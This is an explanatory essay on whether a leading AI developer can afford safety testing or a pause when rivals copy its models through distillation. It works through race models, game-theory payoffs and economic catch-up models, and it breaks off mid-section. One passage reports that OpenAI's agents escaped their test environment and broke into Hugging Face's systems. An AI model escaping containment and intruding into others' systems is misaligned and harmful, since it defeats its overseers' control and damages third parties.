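# Can a frontier AI leader afford to slow down when rivals copy cheaply?

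## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have led for most of the field's recent history, and several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, follow some months behind. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A company that is behind can close part of the gap more cheaply by training its own model on text generated by a leading model.

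Some conclude from cheap copying that a frontier leader (the developer, or group of developers, with the most capable models at a given time) has almost no time to spare for safety testing, let alone a pause, because rivals would soon take its place. Others think that companies that advance by copying would run out of things to copy soon after the leader stopped. The two camps often agree on how much copying goes on but disagree about what a follower could do without it.

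### How one model learns from another

A language model predicts text piece by piece, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants its model to improve at word problems. It sends the teacher a question: three pens cost 2 euros, so what do twelve pens cost? The teacher replies that twelve pens make four groups of three, that each group costs 2 euros, and that the total is 8 euros. The developer saves the question and the reply as one entry in a training file, then does the same with many thousands of other questions. Training adjusts the student's weights so that, given the question, it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's reply. If $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the successive pieces of the reply, training lowers the quantity

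$$-\log p(y_1 \mid x)-\log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)-\dots-\log p(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the next piece. The developer never needs the teacher's weights. An ordinary paid account will do.

Much distillation is routine. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller, faster Gemini Flash. The dispute concerns companies that distil someone else's model to build a competing product, in breach of the seller's terms. Toner stressed that even then, distillation shortens or replaces some phases of training but cannot reproduce a whole model.

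A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The text it writes while doing so, called its reasoning trace, is richer training material than the answer alone, because a model trained only on answers has to find the method by itself. Developers often hide the trace or show a summary. Reinforcement learning doesn't require another model's answers. The developer lets the model attempt a problem many times and rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. A follower with enough chips and enough problems with checkable answers can do this alone.

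Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot cut off their access the way it can by closing a customer's account.

A leader's public lead is the time between its release of a model and a follower's release of an equally capable one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed by about four months on average in 2026. The internal lead is measured instead from the leader's best unreleased model, which outsiders seldom see. They got a glimpse in September 2026, when OpenAI revealed, within a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra, that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

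### The argument against slowing down

Set out as premises, with the evidence that bears on each, the argument runs:

1. Copying is cheap and fast. Distillation experiments test this, as do the leaders' reports of large-scale copying.
2. So the lead is short. Measurements of the gap bear on this directly.
3. Safety work costs time. The evidence is what testing has cost leaders, and what they did when it held them up.
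4. A lost lead is costly or dangerous. Formal models of races examine one part of this, namely whether a close rival makes a leader cut safety work.
5. So the leader cannot afford to slow down.

The fourth premise has two versions. The first is that a rival could overtake the leader. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this version in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The second version is that a rival does harm just by being close. The researcher Carl Shulman argued this in May 2025, in the discussion under the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He said that a slowdown by the United States alone narrows the international gap, which leaves less slack for making advanced systems safe and less ability to pause later, when a pause would count for more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026)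 describes a similar danger. In a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

Critics have disputed individual premises. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, disputes the third. He estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which is very little compared with his estimate of a tenfold American advantage in computing power. His argument works for rules about testing and disclosure, but hardly for a six-month halt. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, dispute the fourth premise, arguing that the race has no finish line and that being ahead brings only temporary rewards.

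The list also leaves unstated the assumption that the follower keeps its full speed while the leader stands still. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and spends three months on extra testing. Its lead falls to one month only if this assumption holds, and the reply is that it does not.

### The reply

1. Followers advance by copying what the leader makes available. Attempts to train strong models without frontier outputs test this, and reports of copying help to the extent that they show dependence.
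2. A leader that stops offers nothing new to copy. Whether this holds depends on how followers learn, and on which of those channels a leader can close.
3. So followers stall too. Models of catch-up bear on this, and so does the record of what followers did when leaders withheld access.

Shulman met this reply in the same discussion, where a contributor who writes as Larks gave three reasons why the race might not tighten if one country paused alone. The other country might gain so large a lead that it had more slack than anyone before. It might feel less rushed and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been a fast follower, copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the third reason had some truth, but he still expected the gap to close, and he expected most of the slowdown to come early, when it matters less.

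The essay *America First*, which appeared on Substack after the July 2026 staff letter on pacing AI development, applies the reply to the United States and China. It starts from the awkward fact that some people believe both that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese progress comes from borrowing from American models. If the second belief is largely true, American restraint might slow everyone without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and asks what proportion of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models, which nobody knows.

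Two quantities make the disagreement more exact. A follower's own rate is how fast it would improve with no new outputs or methods from the leader. Its copying rate is the share of the gap to the released frontier that it closes each month by copying. In an invented example, a follower is 10 points behind on a scale of ability, with a copying rate of 20% a month and an own rate of 1 point a month. In the first month after the leader halts, the follower gains 2 points by copying and 1 by its own work. When the gap has shrunk to 2 points, it gains 0.4 points a month by copying and still gains 1 by its own work. Once level, it has nothing left to copy and moves ahead at 1 point a month. If its own rate were zero, it would approach the leader's level but never pass it.

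So "stall" means that the follower stops advancing near the leader's released level, some time after the leader stops. Even a follower that depends wholly on copying would close most of a halted leader's public lead. This largely answers Bessent's fear of being overtaken, but does much less to answer Shulman's, which was about how close the follower would be. The follower's own rate of progress is also probably not zero. Toner thinks it unlikely that distillation is the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up, and she describes their scientists as innovative.

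### Four kinds of slowdown

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses "slowing down" to include a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort towards less risky work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers can show that they are safe. For a leader with followers, four choices need to be distinguished because they have different effects on its internal lead and on the amount of material available for rivals to copy.

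| Slowdown | The leader's internal progress | What followers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Longer testing before release | Slows if the next model has to wait for the results | The same model, later |
| Delayed release while internal work continues | Continues | Nothing new until the release |
| Less computing power for new abilities | Slows | New models, each a smaller step |
| Halt to training | Stops | Existing models, for as long as the leader keeps selling them |

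OpenAI slowed down in more than one way in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials thought GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. OpenAI then had to postpone the model's general release and offer it in tiers with limited access. OpenAI also came closer to a halt when it paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

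The reply works best when the leader delays a release, because followers get nothing new to copy while the leader's internal lead can grow. *America First* relies on this point in suggesting that American developers could slow the public frontier and still keep their lead. A delay keeps a dangerous model away from the public but does little about accidents inside the company. The agents that reached Hugging Face, for example, got out of a test environment. Halting training deals with such accidents more directly, but it also stops the leader's internal progress while followers keep learning from whatever the leader has already released.

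### Copying followers and peer rivals

A copying follower is a developer that trails the frontier and relies partly on the leader's outputs or published methods. A peer rival is close to the leader, has comparable computing power and has little need to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic are peer rivals, and if either stopped, the other would carry on at nearly the same speed.

The reply covers only followers that copy the leader. Peers face something more like the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Followers could also keep copying if only one leading developer halted. If OpenAI stopped and Anthropic did not, they could copy Anthropic. The reply therefore works only if "the leader" means every developer at the front,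 acting together or under a common rule.

Companies can also move between categories. According to Anthropic, Chinese models are close behind partly because of copying and partly because of advanced American chips, which Chinese developers smuggle in or use in data centres abroad. A slowdown by the leader would not affect that supply of chips, and with enough of them, a follower that copies could become a peer rival.

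### How followers learn, and what withholding a model closes

When a leader keeps a new model to itself, followers cannot distil its outputs. They also cannot use it in their research to write code or speed up experiments, the way Anthropic says Chinese developers use American models. But older models stay on sale, and open-weight ones stay in circulation permanently. DeepSeek, for instance, built distilled versions of its reasoning model R1 on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

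A leader can publish how a model works without releasing it, or sell the model and keep the method secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Grace lists publishing less among the ways a company can slow others down.

The knowledge that something is possible is harder to contain. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how it had made it. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release itself showed the approach could work at scale, so competitors could put their effort into a confirmed target. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made the same point about far more advanced AI in a thread that Larks (2024) reposted under the title *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. The thread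 argues that success shows other countries that the thing can be done and gives them something to borrow, steal or imitate. Withholding the model prevents this only if the leader also keeps quiet about the results. OpenAI did not keep quiet when it announced the Millennium Prize proof, and Anthropic publicised what its Mythos Preview model could do when it gave the model to selected partners in April 2026.

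Holding back a release does not stop rivals from hiring the leader's staff or stealing its work. An important training secret may fit into a single sentence, as Toner notes, and researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. A leading model's weights are harder to steal because they probably fill several terabytes, but Toner considers it possible, and a thief who took the weights of an unreleased model would have the model the leader was withholding.

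## Race models: when a close rival makes a leader cut safety work

Carl Shulman worries that a close rival leaves a leader less slack, and he helped write a formal version of this argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, where a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Later models change these assumptions, and some reach opposite conclusions about close races.

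### Safety as the lead divided by enmity

Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at $e=1$ it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

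Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team leads the second by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake only by going just below $s-\Delta$. It would then succeed with a probability of about $s-\Delta$, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1-e)$. So it holds back as long as

$$s(1-e)\ \ge\ s-\Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s\ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

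The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or complete safety if that ratio is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, and would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, which lowers the risk to 60%. At that level of enmity, it would need a lead of 0.5 to be completely safe.

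A lead of 1 in these units equals everything a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If the lead is measured in months, its length matters only relative to the time that safety work takes. If full precautions took ten months, a two-month lead would count as 0.2. If they took two months, the same lead would count as 1, and the leader could take every precaution even at the highest enmity. A real developer therefore can't use the formula to work out how careful it can be until someone has measured how long safety work takes.

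### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With $\mu=2$ and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
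| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal to who wins. Then only weak teams cut safety work, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

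Giving teams more information can increase the risk, which surprised the authors. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take the fewest risks. When capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak, which is less likely when the importance of skill, $\mu$, is high. Knowing only their own capability can still be the riskier case when both enmity and $\mu$ are low. With both at 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk if they know only their own capability and 67% if they know each other's.

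Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, mostly disagreed with Armstrong and colleagues. Their model has states racing to deploy a powerful military technology that might cause a disaster for all of them. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The reduced competition usually outweighs the safety cuts, so public information is generally less risky than private information. They also found that races tend to be more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage brings a large increase in the chance of victory. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

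### When a longer lead or safer technology does not help

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions under which a longer lead makes the whole race more dangerous, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a longer lead never makes the leader less safe. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. At each step a state can wait, deploy the most powerful technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states, and both consider it worse than losing.

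If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, it waits until it has caught up, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. If hostility is high and the state behind has a fair chance of winning, it gambles on technology it barely understands. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. Closing the gap lowers the shared risk in this case, because both states can then compete with versions they understand better. For AI, measures to slow a hostile follower could therefore make it more reckless, unless they put it so far behind that it gives up.

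*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that fear of falling behind leads people to take more risks. Participants played a race of at least five rounds and could choose unsafe moves that raised their own chance of a setback. Their taste for risk only partly explained their choices, which also depended on fear of falling behind, the opponent's moves and their own early habits. But setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, so the game did not test whether people would endanger everyone to catch up.

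Making the technology safer can also backfire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the most powerful version of a weapon causes a disaster in 40% of uses and a weaker version in 5%, so two rival states both use the weaker one. Research then cuts the 40% to 20%, which is low enough that both states switch, and the risk per use rises from 5% to 20%. Further safety research would then lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research is less likely to backfire in this way between bitter rivals, because they would already be using the most powerful version.

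A leader can also use the gap to bargain. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous line of work. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain holds only for some sizes of gap. A trailing AI developer that can get much of what it wants through distillation would have less reason to accept the deal.

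### Races in which rivals can copy

Cheap copying may change both parts of the ratio $\Delta/e$. It shortens the lead, but it could also make losing less painful if the loser can reproduce the winner's product within months. If copying halves the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and also halves enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety level stays at 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a given number, so their model doesn't determine how far copying would lower it.

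*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a term for what the loser keeps. The first developer to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) expects

$$(1-S)\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,$$

where $V$ is the value of the market, $\pi$ the probability that the AI is aligned, $D$ the cost of a catastrophe, $I$ the investment and $S$ the follower's share of the market. The paper takes $S$ to be close to zero. Cheap copying would raise it. If $V$ and $D$ are equal and the investment is negligible, deploying beats a world where nobody deploys once $\pi$ exceeds 50%, provided the follower gets nothing. If the follower ends up with half the market, $\pi$ has to exceed 67%. A leader that expects imitators would need to be surer of its model before releasing it.

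*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the extreme case, in which every lab immediately receives every other lab's findings. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on research into new capabilities. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Going slower gives safety researchers time to learn more before each new level of capability.

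A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by about 0.083, or 8.3%. This is not the same as lowering the probability of catastrophe by 8.3 percentage points. Of the 8.3%, 0.25% comes from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5% from each lab counting only its own third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5% from the value of better odds in the contest for the prize. Under a common rule covering all three labs, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25%.

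Instant sharing also brings each lab's figure down to 0.25%. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances the frontier for every lab, so each has to take the whole danger into account. Distillation is far from instant sharing. Gan notes that real releases come with a lag, which restores part of the contest, and that labs keep some research private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, and its sharing runs in every direction, whereas a copying follower takes from the leader and may give little back. None of the models described so far includes a follower that copies part of the leader's work after a delay of some months.

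### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is each side's better choice whatever the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-off game of this kind between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) also models the race this way.

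The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the answer depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose winning with an AI under control is worth 1, losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth −1, a disaster is worth −9 to each side, and the payoff is 0 if neither side builds. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one side's expected payoff under three assumptions about danger.

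| One side's choice, then the rival's | 5% chance that the winner loses control | 20% chance that the winner loses control | 20% chance of disaster from every AI built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build, pause | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Build, build | −0.45 | −1.80 | −3.24 |
| Pause, build | −1.40 | −2.60 | −2.60 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the payoff is 0.50 for building and 0 for pausing. If the rival builds, it is −0.45 for building and −1.40 for pausing. Above 10%, building is worse than pausing when the rival has paused. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, the game then becomes a stag hunt, where each side wants to do whatever the other does. An agreement to pause would then hold without punishments, as long as each side could be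 sure the other would keep to it.

In the right-hand column, a second AI adds a second chance of disaster, so pausing is better whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, that is true whenever each AI carries a risk above about 11%. In the discussion beneath the essay, the essay's author accepts that the game can take this form if a loser's uncontrolled AI can also cause a catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is the motive for racing to build it, then the race also risks great-power war and loss of control. They therefore call the situation a "trust dilemma". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) models a front-runner and a laggard choosing between racing and a moratorium. According to a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, *The Selfish Moratorium*, racing is not always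 the dominant strategy, and under some conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and co-founded the research non-profit Resolution. In a 2026 comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving went further, saying that it was not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma," he wrote, because the situation is very dangerous and each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. He added that this depends on how much danger there is. He had told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that agreement among fewer than ten people could slow AI down, but that the heads of the labs were interested only in steps that weren't unilateral.

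In the right-hand column, Irving is correct even if nobody follows the lab that stops. In the middle column, he is correct only if others do follow, because a lab that pauses while its rival builds gets −2.60 instead of −1.80. In the left-hand column, a lab that stops gives up an advantage and its rival has a strong reason to continue. thezvi did not yet agree with Irving that stopping alone was rational, but was much less confident than two weeks earlier that Irving was wrong.

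The models show that the answer depends on the probability of disaster, how bad a disaster would be compared with the value of winning, and whether an extra builder adds to the danger. They contain no evidence about what those quantities are today. Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and 25% as a lower case. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates range from 5% to 10%. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but they fall on both sides of the essay's 10% threshold. The threshold also varies with how someone values the outcomes, and is 50% for someone who thinks winning would be as good as a disaster would be bad.

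### Whether one stop leads to another

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally models a close version of the claim that one lab's stop makes it easier for others to stop. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Going further raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Technology that already exists is safe to use. At some point the risk of another step outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has dropped out. A firm that reaches this point can stop without fear of being left behind, because it knows its rival will see the stop and follow, so neither firm goes past this point.

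The result depends on each firm seeing the other's decision immediately. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If news is slow and each firm also thinks its rival is probably the kind that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only while the most capable model is ahead of it. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress does. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can be. Above 1, racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium,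 but pacing (moving no faster than safety research once level with it) still is.

In the middle range, whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the rival will do once it catches up. If the rival will keep racing, a leader at the safety threshold earns 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start. If the rival would join it in pacing, slowing is the better choice. Above the upper limit, the leader gains from a short slowdown even against a rival that never slows, because the leader's own model determines how dangerous the situation is and holding it back lowers the risk until the rival catches up. A firm whose rival is already level can't lower the risk this way, since the rival would keep advancing the frontier.

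Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival sees the new model and reacts. In the middle range, mutual pacing survives only if each firm's models become visible soon after it builds them. The gap between internal and released models is therefore a problem for labs trying to slow down together, though a large internal lead may give one of them time to slow down alone.

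One lab's restraint can reduce the danger even if its rivals only slow down. In Gan's model of three labs, when one cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is smaller, they may speed up when a lab slows slightly.

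Better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that can quickly detect when its rival stops is tempted to wait and stop second. At moderate levels of trust, modestly faster detection can therefore undo an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped early. Only much faster detection restores that equilibrium.

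## Catch-up models: what happens to a follower when the leader stops

Since the 1960s, economists have studied how countries catch up with the most productive one by copying it, and why some never do. Their models describe what happens to a follower as it runs out of things to copy, but unlike the race models, they leave out catastrophe and, for the most part, strategy.

### Progress that depends on the gap

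Nelson and Phelps (1966) noted in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier, probably because they could tell good ideas from bad ones in farm journals and seed companies' material. They then built two models of how the technology in use, $A$, trails the best technology known, $T$.

The simpler model has a fixed delay, so people today use whatever was best $w$ years ago. If discovery stopped, they would keep improving at the old speed for another $w$ years and then stop, level with the frontier. The case against slowing down often rests on the same assumption, that a follower keeps its full speed until it catches up. Nelson and Phelps found a fixed delay unreasonable because it does not depend on how profitable the unused techniques would be.

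In their other model, the speed of adoption depends on the size of the gap:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\Phi\,(T-A),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of the gap that users close each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier grows by 2% a year and users close 5% of the gap. The gap settles where the frontier is 40% above the technology in use, because 5% of that gap is exactly 2% growth. If the frontier grew by 4% a year, the gap would settle at 80%. A faster frontier pulls its followers along faster and also leaves them further behind. If the frontier stopped, the gap would shrink quickly at first, then ever more slowly, and never quite close.

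Nobody behind the frontier in that model can invent anything. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, used a version for countries that can:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=g+c\left(\frac{A_m}{A}-1\right).$$

Here $A$ is a country's productivity, $A_m$ is the leading country's productivity, $g$ is the growth the country gets from its own research, and $c$ measures how readily it adopts the leader's technology. More schooling raises both $g$ and $c$. A country with a lower $g$ than the leader eventually grows as fast as the leader but stays behind by a constant proportion.

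Benhabib and Spiegel also tried a version in which copying becomes harder when the leader is very far ahead. Catch-up is then fastest when the follower is moderately far behind, and a country falls behind for good if $g$ and $c$ add up to less than the leader's growth rate. Data for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured this version, though not decisively. The estimates implied that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the threshold was estimated from the same 35 years of growth.

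They also had trouble separating a country's own innovation from its copying. Their base estimate of the own-innovation effect was negative, which they considered implausible, and it became positive only after they dropped a constant term from the equation. Separating the two was hard even with 35 years of data on 84 countries, and it will hardly be easier with a few years of model releases from a few AI developers.

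In a later growth model by the economist Nancy Stokey, a country that reverses the policies that brought in outside technology goes through a "lost decade" of slow growth, and its income is permanently lower. This fits the view that followers depend on what they take from the leader, but the result comes from a calibrated model in which the world frontier keeps moving throughout.

### Copying gets dearer

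Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, explain catch-up by cost. Copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range", so followers gain on leaders, but copying costs tend to rise and the followers slow down. As Benhabib and Spiegel set out the model, the cost of copying one more idea is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{\sigma},$$

where $N_2/N_1$ compares the number of products the follower can make with the number the leader can make. With $\sigma=1$, a follower that has copied 90% of what the leader has pays three times as much for the next idea as it did at 30%.

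When the leader stops, it adds no new ideas, so its followers use up the ones that are cheap to copy. At some point inventing becomes a better use of their money. Benhabib and Spiegel sketch a follower that can assign its skilled people to imitation or invention. In the simplest case, it assigns all of them to imitation while its proportional gap with the leader is above $g/c$, and all of them to invention once the gap is smaller.

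Heavy copying is therefore weaker evidence that a developer depends on the leader. The developer may copy a lot because that is the best use of its staff while the leader is ahead. It would then have made little independent progress, but could start making it much faster once there was nothing left worth copying.

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, made the first measurements of what imitation costs in industry, using data on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and for about half the products imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the 48 products,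 so the figures for those are the innovating firms' own estimates.

Imitating about one product in seven cost at least as much as developing the original. Often the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily get. A similar lack of know-how may limit how much a developer can learn from another model's outputs, which need not reveal how its maker trained it. Mansfield's percentages are a poor guide to the cost of distillation, because they include spending on factories, prototypes and starting up marketing.

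Patents did little to stop imitators. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. According to the firms, a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose its secrets.

Firms routinely launched new products anyway, usually because they expected to profit even after imitators arrived. But Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that firms would not have introduced about half of the patented products without patent protection, although most of those were drugs. Barro and Sala-i-Martin likewise conclude that weak intellectual property rights leave leaders with too little incentive to invent. If cheap copying cut expected profits enough, it could therefore slow the AI frontier without anyone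 deciding to slow it.

### A halt, worked through

The equation below is an original illustration that simplifies Benhabib and Spiegel's equation by measuring ability in points instead of proportions. One point is the progress the leader makes in a normal month. Nobody has fitted the simplified equation to data on AI.

$$\text{follower's progress per month}=g+c\times(\text{gap to the released frontier})$$

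Here $g$ is the follower's own rate and $c$ its copying rate. Assume for now that the leader releases everything as soon as it has built it. If the leader advances at rate $r$, the gap grows by $r$ each month and shrinks by the follower's progress. It stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at a gap of

$$\frac{r-g}{c}.$$

With $r=1$, a steady six-month lead is a gap of six points. Many pairs of $g$ and $c$ produce that lead. A follower with its own rate of $g=0.8$ and a copying rate of $c=3.3\%$ a month is six months behind, and so is one with $g=0.2$ and $c=13.3\%$. Even a precise measurement of the lead therefore cannot show how much a follower depends on copying.

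The two followers behave differently once the leader halts. After $t$ months the gap is

$$\frac{r}{c}\,e^{-ct}-\frac{g}{c},$$

which reaches zero after

$$t=\frac{\ln(r/g)}{c}\ \text{months}.$$

The table applies this to a six-month lead. The last column shows what would happen if the leader could also stop all copying of models it had already released, so that the follower had to cover six points at its own rate.

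| Follower's own rate | Copying rate per month | Share of its progress that came from copying | Months to draw level after a halt | Months if copying also ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 20% | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 50% | 8.3 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 80% | 12.1 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 15.8% | 95% | 18.9 | 120 |

After the leader halts, the follower needs at least as long as the lead to catch up, because it was moving at the leader's speed before the halt and can only slow down as the gap shrinks. For catching up to take twice as long as the lead, about 80% of the follower's progress has to come from copying. For a given share of copying, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is the same for leads of any length. With the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimates, the times in the fourth column would run from 4.5 to 12.6 months.

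The third column corresponds to the proportion that *America First* calls for measuring. It determines how much a leader gains by halting, as a multiple of its lead. The measurement would be useful, though a follower may copy by choice rather than out of necessity.

The more dependent follower needs most of its extra time to close the second half of the gap. The follower with an own rate of 0.8 closes the first three of the six points in 3.2 months, and the follower with an own rate of 0.05 does so in 4.1 months. The remaining three points take them 3.5 and 14.9 months. A follower's dependence therefore does little in the first few months of a halt to keep it from coming close to the leader, which is Carl Shulman's worry. After drawing level, the heavily dependent follower would need another 20 months to move one point ahead.

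### Shorter halts and smaller slowdowns

If a leader with a four-month lead halts for three months, a follower at full speed would cut the lead to one month. Under the equation, the lead shrinks slightly less, to 1.2 months if the follower's own rate is 0.8, 1.5 if it is 0.5 and 1.7 if it is 0.2. A follower that only copied would still cut the lead to 1.9 months.

The recovery after the leader resumes matters more. The gap grows back towards four months, because its steady size depends only on $r$, $g$ and $c$, which have not changed. Half of the lost lead returns in 3.5 months if the follower's own rate is 0.2, and in 13.9 months if it is 0.8. A short halt therefore reduces the lead for a few months against a dependent follower, but for years against a mostly independent one.

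A permanent slowdown changes the steady gap between the leader and the follower. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead cuts its speed by 10%, from 1 point a month to 0.9.

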